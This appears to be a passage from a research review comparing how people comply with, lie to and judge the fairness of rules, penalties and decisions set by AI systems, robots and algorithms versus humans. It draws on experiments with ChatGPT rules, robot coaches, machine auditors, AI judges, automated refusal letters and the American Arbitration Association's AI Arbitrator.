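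The averages combine several types of respondent. With ChatGPT's rule, 31% said they would obey regardless of how many others did, and 22% said they never would. Another 31% were conditional rule-followers, who said they would follow the rule only if enough others did. The rest gave answers that fit none of these patterns. The proportions for the human's rule were similar.

*People Are Conditional Rule Followers* (Desmet and Engel, 2017) had found the same tendency among 120 students in Hamburg. The students earned €0.10 for each slider they moved to the middle of a line, up to 48 sliders. An unenforced rule limited how many they were supposed to move. When the limit was 41, 37% said they would obey if none of the other five members of their group did, and 53% if all five did. When the limit was five, and obeying meant giving up far more money, the figures were 18% and 24%.

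Learning that nobody else obeyed did not make these students less obedient than when they decided alone. Gächter and colleagues found nearly the opposite in a traffic-light experiment where participants watched the recorded moves of earlier players. Law-abiding players made little difference, but a single rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered compliance by about eight percentage points. When all six players in a group jumped the light, compliance fell from 77% to 55%. Different starting levels of compliance may explain the contrast. Most of the Hamburg students already ignored the rule when alone, so there was more room for good examples to raise compliance than for bad ones to lower it, whereas most of the traffic-light players already obeyed.

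Compliance with rules set by an AI system could therefore depend more on what people see their neighbours doing than on what they think of the system. In principle, visible violations could tip a population from high compliance to low.

### Feeling close to the rule-setter

The relational account of fair treatment suggests that people should care whether an authority belongs to their group. The nearest measure of this in the coins experiment was how close participants felt to the other party, which they reported by adjusting the overlap between two circles representing themselves and that party. On a scale from 1 to 11, they rated their closeness to other Prolific users at 5.7 on average and to ChatGPT at 3.9.

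In the coins task, closeness made little difference to compliance. Among people who felt relatively close to ChatGPT, 66.8% followed its rule, compared with 61.7% of those who felt distant, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap for the human's rule was even smaller. Closeness mattered more in the conditional choices, where each extra point on the scale was associated with about two percentage points more compliance.

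This may explain the human's slight lead in those choices. ChatGPT scored nearly two points lower on closeness, which would predict a shortfall of three or four percentage points. The average shortfall was about three, and it disappears when Suri and colleagues adjust for closeness. This evidence is only suggestive, since the shortfall was not statistically significant even before the adjustment. Closeness may also reflect personality, because people who feel connected to both strangers and chatbots may be more agreeable.

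People's general opinions about AI did not predict whether they followed ChatGPT's rule, at least for a rule this trivial. Those who disliked or feared AI were about as likely to wait for the sign as those who welcomed it.

### A cheap rule with nothing to argue about

Obeying cost even less than it appears, because the researchers paid a bonus for only one of the study's four parts, picked at random. If each part was equally likely to be picked, waiting for the sign cost $0.30 on average. Higher costs probably reduce obedience. When Desmet and Engel's students decided alone, 32% obeyed the rule that cost them €0.70 in earnings, and 17% obeyed the one that cost €4.30. People might abandon a machine's rule sooner than a person's as the cost rises, but the coins experiment could not have detected this.

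The rule also had no purpose that anyone could object to. Alam and Rai's experiments on protesters suggest that people become less willing to obey an authority when they think it has punished someone for doing right, but collecting coins raised no moral question. Participants encountered the rule only once, so they had no time to grow tired of it or to learn whether its author deserved their cooperation. Suri and colleagues suggest testing rules that carry moral weight, having people encounter a rule repeatedly, and letting them vote on a rule-setter or contest its decisions.

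More important for the question of fair treatment, nobody judged the participants. They had no case to argue, no decision to appeal and no official who might have been polite or rude. The experiment therefore did not vary voice or respect, and its result is compatible with both explanations of why procedure matters. A machine did not check anything participants reported either, so the experiment provides no evidence about cheating.

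### Orders from robots

Participants in the coins experiment read the rule on a screen and could ignore it without anyone objecting. Experiments with robots add an authority that can object. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) asked people to practise finding military vehicles in blurry radar images until they felt ready for a test. A human or robot coach, either beside them or on live video, urged them to keep practising the first four times they asked to move on. The researchers measured compliance as the time between the first request and the fifth, when practice ended. They ran the experiment first with 60 civilians and then with 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, where all the coaches were in the room.

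In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) gave participants a duller task. According to SWPS University in Poland, where the study took place, participants changed the extensions of computer files one by one. If they paused for more than ten seconds, a human experimenter or a humanoid robot called Pepper told them to carry on.

The same group had earlier adapted Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give what they believed were electric shocks to a stranger. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) had a professor give the orders to 20 people and a robot give them to another 20. The shock scale stopped at ten buttons because current practice does not allow higher supposed voltages, according to Science in Poland's *People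 will do harm when a robot tells them to*.

| Experiment | Measure of compliance | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and colleagues | Waited for the sign | 63.9% | 64.3% |
| Haring and colleagues, civilians | Extra practice | 21.5 minutes | 9.7 minutes |
| Haring and colleagues, cadets | Extra practice | 27.6 minutes | 9.3 minutes |
| Maj and colleagues | Obeyed orders to keep working | 75% | 63% |
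| Grzyb and colleagues | Pressed all ten buttons | 90% | 90% |

The tie in the shock experiment is weak evidence that the two conditions produce equal obedience. With 20 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is almost 19 percentage points either way. Nearly everyone in both groups obeyed, which also left little room for a difference to appear.

Haring and colleagues found a much larger gap, which was similar whether the robot was a small humanoid, a disc-shaped cleaning robot with a camera on top or a humanoid about six feet tall. Rank may explain part of the human coach's advantage among the cadets, because the coach was a fourth-year cadet and most of the participants were probably in their first year, but it cannot explain the civilians' behaviour. The study had no group without a coach, so people with a robot coach might have done some of their ten minutes of practice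 anyway.

Even so, people often obey a robot when they would rather stop. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes an earlier University of Manitoba study in which participants renamed files. Under a small, childlike robot, 46% kept going for 80 minutes even after indicating that they wanted to quit, compared with 86% under a human experimenter.

People may also obey a robot but put in less effort. Maj and colleagues' participants took an average of 82 seconds per file and changed 224 files under the robot, compared with 23 seconds and 355 files under the human. Speed differed by much more than output did, so a few very slow workers may have raised the average time. Haring and colleagues' participants, by contrast, searched the images about as accurately for a robot as for a person.

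Social pressure is one plausible reason why a human would have an advantage over a robot but not over ChatGPT. It is awkward to refuse a person who keeps asking, whereas the Prolific user who had supposedly chosen the coins rule would never know who broke it. Haring and colleagues' civilians did practise somewhat longer with a coach in the room than with one on video, though the effect was borderline. Another possible reason is that some participants found the coach's feedback unhelpful, and people may forgive a person for this more readily than a machine. If social pressure is the main reason, the coins experiment is the better guide to how people respond to automated fines and benefit letters, which also arrive without anyone in the room. However, the people who receive them usually have far more than $1.20 at stake.

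## Machines that check reports and impose penalties: laboratory games

Nobody enforced the rule in the coins experiment, but real authorities check and punish. A tax office compares what people declare with what their banks report, and a benefits office looks for earnings that claimants have left out. Economists have given a computer this role in several small games played for money. Some games measure whether people lie more to a machine than to a person. Others measure whether people would choose a machine to punish them or divide their earnings, though that choice may not predict how they would behave under the machine.

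### A card, a report and a possible check

In *Human vs. algorithmic auditors*, Protte and Djawadi (2025) asked 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany to draw a card numbered from 1 to 6 from an urn and look at it in private. Each student then typed a number into a computer. One student in each of the ten sessions won €15 times the number they had reported, so a truthful 2 was worth €30 and a false 6 could be worth €90. Everyone else got €7.50.

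Before collecting the prize, the winner faced a two-stage check. The first stage was a random draw from 1 to 10. If the result was no higher than the reported number, the experimenter looked at the card, so a report of 6 had a 60% chance of being checked and a report of 3 had a 30% chance. If the card did not match the report, a second draw followed, from 1 up to the reported number. The winner still kept the whole prize if this second result was no higher than the number on the card. Otherwise the prize fell to €7.50 times the number on the card.

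Let r be the reported number and a the true one. The chance of a penalty is the chance of a check multiplied by the chance of losing the second draw:

(r / 10) × (r − a) / r = (r − a) / 10.

Each point of exaggeration therefore adds ten percentage points to the risk, whatever the true card. For a winner who drew a 2, the penalty cuts the prize to €15, and the choices look like this:

| Report | Chance of penalty | Prize without penalty | Average prize |
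|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (honest) | 0% | €30 | €30 |
| 3 | 10% | €45 | €42 |
| 4 | 20% | €60 | €51 |
| 5 | 30% | €75 | €57 |
| 6 | 40% | €90 | €60 |

The biggest lie pays best on average, but each step up adds less than the one before. Going from 5 to 6 adds only €3 to the average prize and raises the risk of a penalty from 30% to 40%. A student who was willing to lie but disliked risk might well stop at 4 or 5.

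Protte and Djawadi had filled the urn almost entirely with 2s without telling the students. Everyone drew a 2 except one student, who drew a 1 and reported it honestly, so every report above 2 was a lie. Most experiments on lying can only estimate how much a whole group lied, by comparing its reports with what chance would produce.

The students played under one of four conditions. The experimenter drew numbered balls by hand in two of them, and a computer program ran the draws in the other two. For each kind of checker, one group received the full rules and had to answer questions about them correctly before playing. The other group learned only that a human or a machine would decide whether to check the card and whether to reduce the prize. The odds were the same in all four conditions.

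### The effect of keeping the rules secret

| | Human, rules disclosed | Machine, rules disclosed | Human, rules secret | Machine, rules secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 48 | 41 | 43 | 38 |
| Honest | 52.1% | 51.2% | 60.5% | 42.1% |
| Lied, but reported less than 6 | 35.4% | 39.0% | 18.6% | 10.5% |
| Reported a 6 | 12.5% | 9.7% | 20.9% | 47.4% |

The share of students who lied at all did not differ significantly between the conditions, but the size of the lies did. When students knew the rules, few reported a 6 to either kind of checker. When the rules were secret, about a fifth reported a 6 to the human and nearly half did so to the machine.

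These groups are small. Under disclosed rules, 48% lied to the human and 49% to the machine, but the margin of error on that difference is about 21 percentage points either way, more than three times as wide as in the coins experiment. The true difference could therefore be sizeable in either direction. Under secret rules, the gap in maximum lies is 26 points, with a margin of error of 20. Eighteen students told the maximum lie in one group and nine in the other. If three of the 18 had reported a 5 instead, the gap would have been within the margin of error.

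Protte and Djawadi's main comparison uses the average size of the lie among only the students who lied. When the rules were secret, these students overstated their card by an average of 3.7 to the machine and 3.1 to the human. Random assignment makes the whole groups comparable, but not the liars within them. If a human with secret rules scared timid students into honesty, for example, only the bolder liars would remain in that group, and their average lie would be larger even though nobody had told a bigger one.

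The conclusion holds when honest students are included. Under secret rules, the average overstatement was 2.2 for the machine and 1.2 for the human, a difference that chance would produce about 3% of the time. The average student claimed about €32 too much when facing the machine, compared with €18 when facing the human. This result needs repeating because it is close to the usual 5% threshold, and the researchers did not preregister their predictions and looked at both the frequency and the size of lies. There is stronger evidence that secrecy affected students who faced a machine. The number who told the maximum lie rose from four out of 41 to 18 out of 38 when the rules were secret.

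Secrecy may have this effect because it makes moderate lies pointless. Students who know the odds can see that reporting a 4 is safer than reporting a 6, but those who don't may assume that all lies are equally risky. It then makes sense either to tell the truth or to claim the full €90. Moderate lies did become rarer with both kinds of checker when the rules were secret.

That reasoning does not explain why students told more of the biggest lies to the machine. Protte and Djawadi suggest that overstating a number to a person still feels wrong, while doing so to a machine can feel more like placing a bet. Fear of detection should have produced the opposite pattern, since most students in every condition thought that humans make more mistakes than machines. Liars who faced the checker they considered more error-prone did tell bigger lies, by about three quarters of a point. However, the questionnaire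 did not measure how likely students thought a check was. Some may have assumed that a machine with secret rules would rarely look at the card.

The content of the disclosed rules also matters. Students learned from them that bigger claims attracted more checks and bigger lies more penalties, which gave anyone tempted to lie a reason to keep the lie small. Other rules could have the opposite effect once they became public. If a tax office announced that it never audited claims below a certain amount, simple deterrence theory would predict many false claims just below that amount. The experiment supports publishing rules that make large violations riskier, but not publishing every detail of how an authority picks its cases.

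The penalties were also milder than real ones. A student who drew a 2 and lost the second draw left with €15, twice what honest students who had not won took home. Each student also had only about a one in 17 chance of winning the prize draw, so the biggest lie, which added €30 to the average prize, raised expected earnings by less than €2. People may be less willing to risk being caught by a machine when a fine would leave them worse off than if they had never cheated.

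### Lying when nobody can find out

For comparison, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) studied reports to a machine that could not detect lies. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, they asked 468 students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results. Each winning toss paid 2 Swiss francs (about $2), and no one could tell whether a particular student had lied. Some students reported to the experimenter by voice call or text chat. Others filled in an online form or spoke to an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices.

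Honest students would report 50% winning tosses on average, so anything above that measures cheating. If p is the share of tosses that a group reports as wins, and nobody lies to their own disadvantage, the share of losing tosses that the group misreports is

m = 2p − 1.

Students who used the automated voice system reported 60.1% wins, which means they reported about 20% of their losing tosses as wins. Those who used the online form did so with 23% of their losing tosses. The share was much lower when a person received the report in real time, at 8% by voice and 12% by text chat. Typing instead of speaking made little difference, and a recorded human voice did not make students noticeably more honest than a form did.

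Maréchal and colleagues attribute this to concern for social image, the wish to have other people think well of you. A student may know that the experimenter can prove nothing and still not want to sound like a liar. If so, reporting to a person should mainly discourage implausible claims, because a believable lie does little harm to the student's image. The reports fit this prediction. Among students who reported to a person, 8.4% claimed eight or more wins, compared with 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. Chance alone would give that many wins to 5.5% of students. Claims of six or seven wins were about equally common in both groups.

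The researchers found no clear evidence for an alternative explanation, that students wrongly believed a person might catch them. If students had believed this, those who disliked risk should have cheated less, especially with a person, but neither pattern was clear. In a separate survey, 156 people imagined taking part and said they would care much less about the impression they made on an automated system than on a person. People don't always predict their feelings well, but these answers are consistent with what the students did.

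In a second experiment, people who cheat also seemed to seek out machines. The 380 students reported ten coin tosses online, then tossed the coin another ten times and chose whether to report the new results by phone or through an online form. Half chose the form. For each additional win they had reported in the first round, students were about four percentage points more likely to choose it. The researchers suggest that a company could use this choice to decide whom to audit, although that would also cast suspicion on many honest people who dislike phone calls.

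The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if we consider when a person was present. In the card game, every student typed the report into a computer, even when the checker was human, so nobody had to say a false number to anyone. Only the winner would later meet the experimenter. If the presence of a listener is what restrains people, the choice of checker should have made little difference, and under disclosed rules it did make little difference. The gap under secret rules is harder to explain by concern for social image, because no one was listening there either. Perhaps students imagined that an experimenter with secret rules would form an opinion of them, but that one who only drew numbered balls would not.

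When an authority automates, compliance depends on whether better detection makes up for the loss of embarrassment. In the earlier deterrence example, a gain of 100 and a fine of 400 required a detection rate above 25%. If lying to an official feels bad enough to outweigh a gain of 20, a rate just above 20% is enough, because the expected fine then exceeds the remaining gain of 80. If an online form replaces the official and removes that discomfort, the authority must raise the rate above 25% to get the same compliance. Software that compares every claim with payroll records can easily do that. If nobody checks the form, the Zurich results suggest that it will collect more false claims than a telephone line would.

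### Choosing who imposes the penalty

When a check finds a violation, a machine is supposed to be more neutral than a person in imposing the penalty. It can also spare people the unpleasantness of punishing one another.

*Algorithmic Leviathan or Individual Choice* (Markussen, Putterman and Wang, 2023) examines that second advantage. Participants played a game in which everyone gains if all contribute to a common fund, but each person gains more by letting the others pay. People in such games often spend their own money to punish non-contributors. The researchers made the information about contributions unreliable, so someone who had contributed could appear not to have. They also let groups choose between having members punish each other and having a computer apply fixed penalties.

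When information was unreliable, people were reluctant to punish anyone themselves, and this could lead them to choose the computer even when its information was just as poor. Innocent people would be punished by mistake under either system, but under the computer's rule no participant had to punish them. This may be a reason to worry about automated penalties as well as a reason for their popularity, because discomfort at possibly hurting an innocent person is part of what makes human punishers careful.

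The alternative to the computer in this experiment was a group of fellow players, not a human official. Some of the computer's appeal may therefore have come from its being a formal authority with fixed rules, and a human official who followed the same rules might have been just as popular.

Another public goods game did compare a computer with a human in the same role. Four players received 200 points each in every round, and a fifth player acted as an outside observer. Each point a player put into the common project earned each of the four players half a point. The rule was to contribute all 200. Players who contributed less had to take a penalty, and chose whether the computer or the observer would impose it.

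In one version of the game, the computer and the observer had to follow the same fixed table of penalties. A second version had a mild table and a harsh one. The computer picked one at random, while the observer could choose. For a player who had contributed 100 points, the mild penalty was 95 points and the harsh one was 150. In a third version, players did not know the penalties in advance.

Players who had broken the rule badly tended to prefer the computer when they could not be sure how severe the penalty would be. Self-interest explains this preference as well as the idea that people who expect condemnation from a human will welcome a machine. With two penalty tables, the computer's penalty for contributing 100 points averaged 122.5, so anyone who expected the observer to pick the harsh table more than half the time would lose less, on average, by choosing the computer.

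Players also rated how fair their penalty was, and their ratings of the computer and the observer were similar with one exception. When the observer could have chosen the harsh table but chose the mild one, players found the penalty fairer than the same mild penalty from the computer. They did not do so when a fixed table left the observer no choice. Leniency seems to count only when it comes from someone who could have been harsher, and a program that happens to apply the mild table has not chosen to be lenient. Players did not rate the observer's harsh penalties as reliably less fair than the computer's.

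Since the players picked their own punisher, those who chose the observer may have been people who trusted others and gave kinder ratings. Discretion can also weaken deterrence, which the ratings do not measure, because the expected penalty falls if people come to expect leniency.

This game measured compliance by players' contributions, but it cannot show whether a computer's penalties increase compliance, because players chose their punisher only after contributing and everyone in a given version had the same choice. Average contributions did not differ significantly across the three versions, ranging from 159 to 166 points. Many players contributed less than the rule required despite the penalties. A player who contributed 100 points instead of 200 gained 50 but then lost at least 95 under the published tables.

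### Preferring the algorithm but not its decisions

Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, tested directly whether people choose a machine because it is neutral. Their 212 participants, nearly all students, took part online. Most of them first earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent. The researchers then paired these players, and each chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute the pair's tokens. If the two disagreed, chance decided whose choice counted.

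The human was another participant, who received a flat €10 and was told to decide fairly. The algorithm imitated the answers of 506 people in an earlier survey. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other had earned none, about 76% of the survey respondents left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76%.

To create a possible source of bias, the researchers had asked everyone at the start which of two paintings they preferred. Earlier research had found that even such a trivial preference can lead people to favour those who share it. The human decision-maker and both players knew one another's choices in one condition but not in the other. If people value a machine for its neutrality, more of them should choose it when the human might be biased.

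Knowing about the paintings barely changed whom players chose. They picked the algorithm 63% of the time without the information and 64% of the time with it. The share was also about the same whether the human was more likely to favour the player or the player's partner. Players had noticed the threat of bias, since knowing about the paintings lowered their later ratings of fairness by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. However, a shared taste in paintings is a weak reason to expect favouritism, and someone who fears racial prejudice from an official might react differently.

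The algorithm may have been popular partly because players were told that it drew on the views of several hundred people. They may have preferred the judgment of a crowd to that of one stranger. Chugunova and Luhan point out that a player's attitude to risk did not predict the choice, which counts against the idea that people were avoiding one person's whims. But this finding does not show that players would have chosen an algorithm based on fewer people's views.

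After seeing the results, players rated the human's decisions about a quarter of a point fairer than the algorithm's when the outcome and other features of the decision were the same. Losing tokens had a larger effect, lowering the fairness rating by 0.9 points, and a decision that followed no consistent principle lowered it even more, by about 1.4. Players accepted principles other than their own, such as an equal split when they would have rewarded effort, as long as the decision-maker applied one principle throughout.

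The algorithm was less consistent than the human decision-makers, although machines are supposed to be good at consistency. Because it drew separate probabilities for luck, effort and talent, 13% of its decisions followed no consistent principle, compared with 3% of the human ones. Chugunova and Luhan expect more consistent algorithms to overcome the gap in ratings, but their figures suggest that consistency would only partly do so. Inconsistent decisions were rated 1.4 points lower, so having ten percentage points more of them reduced the algorithm's average rating by about 0.14. The quarter-point gap is additional, because it compares decisions that were equally consistent.

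Chugunova and Luhan also suggest that people may comply more readily when they get the kind of decision-maker they prefer, but their experiment did not test compliance. The software moved the tokens as soon as the decision was final, so a player who thought the result unfair could give it a low rating but could not refuse to pay. Players who got the decision-maker they had chosen were no happier with the result than players who did not, so the choice was a poor guide even to acceptance.

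## An AI judge that gives people a hearing

Players in the laboratory games could lie to a machine or choose one to punish them, but they could not argue their case before it, as people usually can in court. A strong version of the relational account implies that arguing before a machine is worthless, because being heard by a program does nothing for a person's standing. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether Americans agree.

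### Three cases that John loses

Each participant read one short story about a 25-year-old called John Smith, and every story ended badly for him. In the first, an arbitrator refused him a refund for a $2,500 camera that he said had a smudged lens. In the second, a court denied him bail after police found four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he received the maximum 15-year sentence for manslaughter after waving a gun at a bank teller, who then died of a heart attack. The refund decision depended on a plain fact and the bail decision on a prediction of what John would do, while the sentence also required a moral judgment.

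Chen and colleagues randomly varied three features of the story. The decision-maker was either an experienced human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. John either had a hearing or did not. In a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, which allowed the algorithm to assess his credibility and emotions. The decision was either too complex to explain simply or interpretable, meaning that anyone could follow the reasoning through a flowchart and see how much each factor mattered. Participants did not see the flowchart.

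They then rated how much they agreed that the procedure was fair, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The first experiment, in September 2020, had 1,710 participants. The second, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086.

| Change in the story | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
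| Interpretable decision instead of an opaque one | +0.31 | +0.30 |

The first row shows the human-AI fairness gap, which is how much less fair people rate an AI decision-maker's procedure than a human's in the same case. In the first experiment, the gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three cases and concluded that higher stakes do not widen the gap. That conclusion is weak because the margin of error on each comparison with the refund case was nearly half a point, about as large as the gap itself.

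The type of case affected ratings more than whether the judge was human or AI. An AI judge sending John to prison received an average rating of about 4.4, while a human arbitrator refusing him a refund received 3.6. Chen and colleagues mention people's distrust of private arbitration as a possible reason.

### How far a hearing closes the gap

The second experiment allows a direct comparison between an AI judge who hears John and a human judge who does not. These are the average ratings:

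| | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| AI judge | 4.08 | 4.30 |

The AI judge with a hearing still scored 0.29 points below the human judge without one, a difference about twice the margin of error. The hearing closed a little less than half of the original gap. About a fifth of participants misremembered whether John had had a hearing, so the experiment may understate the hearing's effect.

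Chen and colleagues argue that the gap can close completely if the AI judge offers a hearing and its decision is also interpretable, an effect they call "algorithmic offsetting". Ratings of an AI judge with both features did not differ significantly from those of a human judge with neither. If the effects add up, the published estimates imply a rating of 4.43 for the AI judge and 4.42 for the human. The same calculation gives a human judge with both features 5.12, so the AI judge is still rated lower when both follow the same procedure. Offsetting is therefore most relevant where the realistic alternative is an official who decides without a hearing and explains little. Chen and colleagues suggest that hearings before an AI judge could be cheap enough to offer in such cases.

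They also conclude that a hearing is worth about as much before an AI judge as before a human one, because the difference in its effect was not significant in either experiment. But a hearing added more for the human judge in both experiments (0.47 points versus 0.13 for the AI in the first, and 0.36 versus 0.23 in the second). Pooling the two estimates gives the human an advantage of about 0.17 points, which is borderline statistically significant. People clearly place some value on a hearing before an AI judge, but probably less than on one before a human.

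### Doubts about accuracy or about being heard

To find out why people thought the AI judge was less fair, Chen and colleagues asked participants in the bail experiment four more questions: how often the decision-maker was right, whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to argue his case. They then estimated how much of the gap in perceived fairness each belief explained, much as Walters and Bolger did for the role of legitimacy in the link between fair treatment and compliance.

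Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Understanding John's perspective accounted for 12%, and his opportunity to speak for only 2%. Chen and colleagues infer that the gap could shrink or reverse as people learn that algorithms make fewer mistakes, as the instrumental explanation predicts.

Voice matters, since a hearing raised ratings for both judges. But the human and the AI judge offered hearings equally often, so voice could explain the gap only if people thought that speaking to a machine was a poorer opportunity, and the figure for voice suggests that they mostly did not.

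Thoroughness also fits more than one explanation. A judge who considers all the facts is more likely to be right, but Lind and colleagues also count an open and accurate assessment of the facts as a sign that an authority takes a person seriously. The questionnaire had no questions about respect or good intentions, which are more clearly relational. And because the researchers did not assign beliefs at random, people who disliked the idea of an AI judge may have rated it lower on everything. The analysis adjusted for trust in legal authorities but not for attitudes to AI.

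The effect of the hearing could be instrumental, because participants read that it let the judge assess John's credibility. Separating this explanation from the relational one would require a version in which John spoke too late to affect the result, which Chen and colleagues did not include. Their results count against the view that a hearing before a machine is worthless, but are consistent with a weaker relational account in which a machine's attention is worth less than a person's.

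### How much a human must do

Real systems often divide the work between a person and a program. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 Americans to rate four ways of dividing it: a human decided alone; an algorithm advised a human who also analysed every case; a human usually relied on the algorithm and only sometimes looked at the case; or the algorithm decided and no human could override it. Each participant read about one arrangement in three policy fields: sending police to places where crime seemed likely, admitting pupils to a school, and choosing where refugees should live. The descriptions did not include the outcome of the decision.

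| Average fairness (1–7) | Human alone | Human always reviews | Human sometimes reviews | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

Participants liked the algorithm best as an adviser and least as the sole decision-maker, though even alone it scored above the midpoint of the scale. The gap between human and algorithm disappeared in policing, because participants rated police officers lower than other officials. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that police violence had damaged trust. The result fits the idea that a machine compares less badly with a human when people already expect the human to treat them unfairly.

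Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's evidence on accuracy conflicts with that of Chen and colleagues. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants thought the algorithm's assessments about as accurate as the human's (4.83 against 4.90 out of 7). Adjusting for these beliefs hardly changed the algorithm's lower fairness score, so something other than expected mistakes must explain the dislike. One candidate is the rule that no human could override the algorithm, which was absent from Chen and colleagues' stories. Leventhal's fairness standards include correctability, so participants may have objected more to having no way to correct a decision than to the machine. The questions also differed, since Chen and colleagues asked how often the judge decided correctly, while Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked how accurate the underlying prediction was. These studies therefore don't settle how much of the fairness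 gap better accuracy would remove.

When an official only sometimes looked at the case, the rating rose to 4.84, not significantly different from the 4.89 for a human working alone. But the participants had no experience of an official approving a mistaken recommendation without reading the file, so this result is weak grounds for a government to automate nearly everything and keep a person in the process for appearance's sake.

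### Reasons in a refusal letter

Giving specific reasons may do more than a hearing to make an automated decision seem fair. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany three official letters. The letters refused an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a mother's request for a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a student's application to a master's course. Each letter either had an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

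The letters also differed in what they explained. One version gave no reason, another said only that the decision followed the applicable regulations, and a third listed the general criteria. The other two applied the criteria to the person and stated either why the person was refused or what would have changed the decision. The mother, for example, was told either that her chosen centres had no free places or that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

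When the letters gave no individual reasons, the automated ones scored at least 0.47 points lower than the signed ones on a seven-point fairness index. The gap shrank to 0.17 when the letters stated the cause of the refusal and to 0.21 when they stated what would have changed the decision. Individual reasons helped both kinds of letter, but the automated ones more. By Henning and Langenbach's estimates, an automated letter that stated the cause scored about 0.6 points higher than a signed letter with no reasons. Explanations offset the disadvantage of automation much more here than in Chen and colleagues' study, perhaps because participants saw an actual explanation rather than only reading that one was possible.

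Both theories can explain the benefit. Specific reasons help an applicant spot a mistake, and they also suggest that someone or something considered the application properly. The sentence about applicable regulations gave applicants no information, but it still raised ratings by 0.3 points for automated letters and 0.4 for signed ones. An agency could therefore make its decisions seem fairer without making them easier to check.

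### From fairness ratings to obedience

Chen and colleagues warn that people may be less inclined to follow laws that AI judges administer. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also expect fully automated procedures to reduce compliance. Both papers rely on earlier research linking fairness to compliance, because their own participants only read stories and had nothing to comply with.

John also had little to comply with. When a court denies him bail, he stays in jail whatever he thinks of the judge, and when an arbitrator refuses his refund, the shop keeps the money. A story would test compliance more directly if the loser were ordered to do something he could refuse to do, such as pay a debt, stay away from a former partner or turn up for trial.

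A rough calculation suggests the effect on behaviour might be small. The 0.58-point gap in the bail experiment is about a third of a standard deviation. In the earlier illustration of how fairness affects compliance through legitimacy, a change of one standard deviation in fairness changed compliance by 0.08 standard deviations. A third of that is less than 0.03. If 64% of people would otherwise comply, as in the coins experiment, compliance would fall by about one percentage point, far too little for that experiment to detect.

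The real effect could be larger, because people who lose their own case react more strongly to an unfair procedure than people who read about someone else's. It could also be zero if the link between fairness and compliance is not causal. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite evidence that answers to vignettes can match real behaviour well. But that evidence comes from studies that encouraged people to compare alternatives, whereas each participant in their own study saw only one way of dividing the work.

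### An AI arbitrator in use

Real cases could provide better evidence. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court, opened its AI Arbitrator to small construction disputes. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), this was the first time a major arbitration body had used an AI tool to generate awards, the binding decisions that end a case. The association trained the tool on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards.

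The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator is less independent than its name suggests. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator*, both sides must agree to use the system, and they submit only documents. The software summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties check and correct the summaries. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. This is closest to the arrangement that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated fairest, provided that the arbitrator examines each case independently. In a video that the law firm Quinn Emanuel quotes, the association said that nobody would trust a system that produced an answer at the press of a button.

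The parties get no oral hearing, but checking the summaries gives them a form of voice. In the American Arbitration Association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, Bridget McCormack, who led the organisation at the launch, argues that people accept outcomes more readily when they feel understood, and that an accurate restatement of their claims can help. But the parties do not see the software's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so they cannot point out a mistake in either before the arbitrator rules.

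The association reports that the system cuts costs by 35–45% and time by 20–25%. As of December 2026, there appear to be no public figures on how often losing parties pay, settle or challenge the awards. Since March 2026, the association has also offered a simulator that it says gives one side a simulated decision (American Arbitration Association, 2026). This could encourage settlements, but there seem to be no figures on its effect either.

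Courts have given little guidance so far. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) noted in May that no court had yet considered whether an award produced with AI assistance was enforceable. The system then handled claims of up to $25,000, and the association has since extended it to commercial disputes. In June, Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reported a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award because of overreliance on AI. Experts interviewed for Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) also linked AI to a rise in challenges to awards. Neither report gives a rate for AI-assisted cases. They do suggest that a party that simply wants to avoid paying, whether or not it feels unfairly treated, can now resist an award by arguing that the arbitrator relied too much on software.

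The available survey evidence concerns trust. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who do not. Using AI may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted AI may have been quicker to use it. In either case, the finding is about arbitration professionals, not the losing parties who have to pay.

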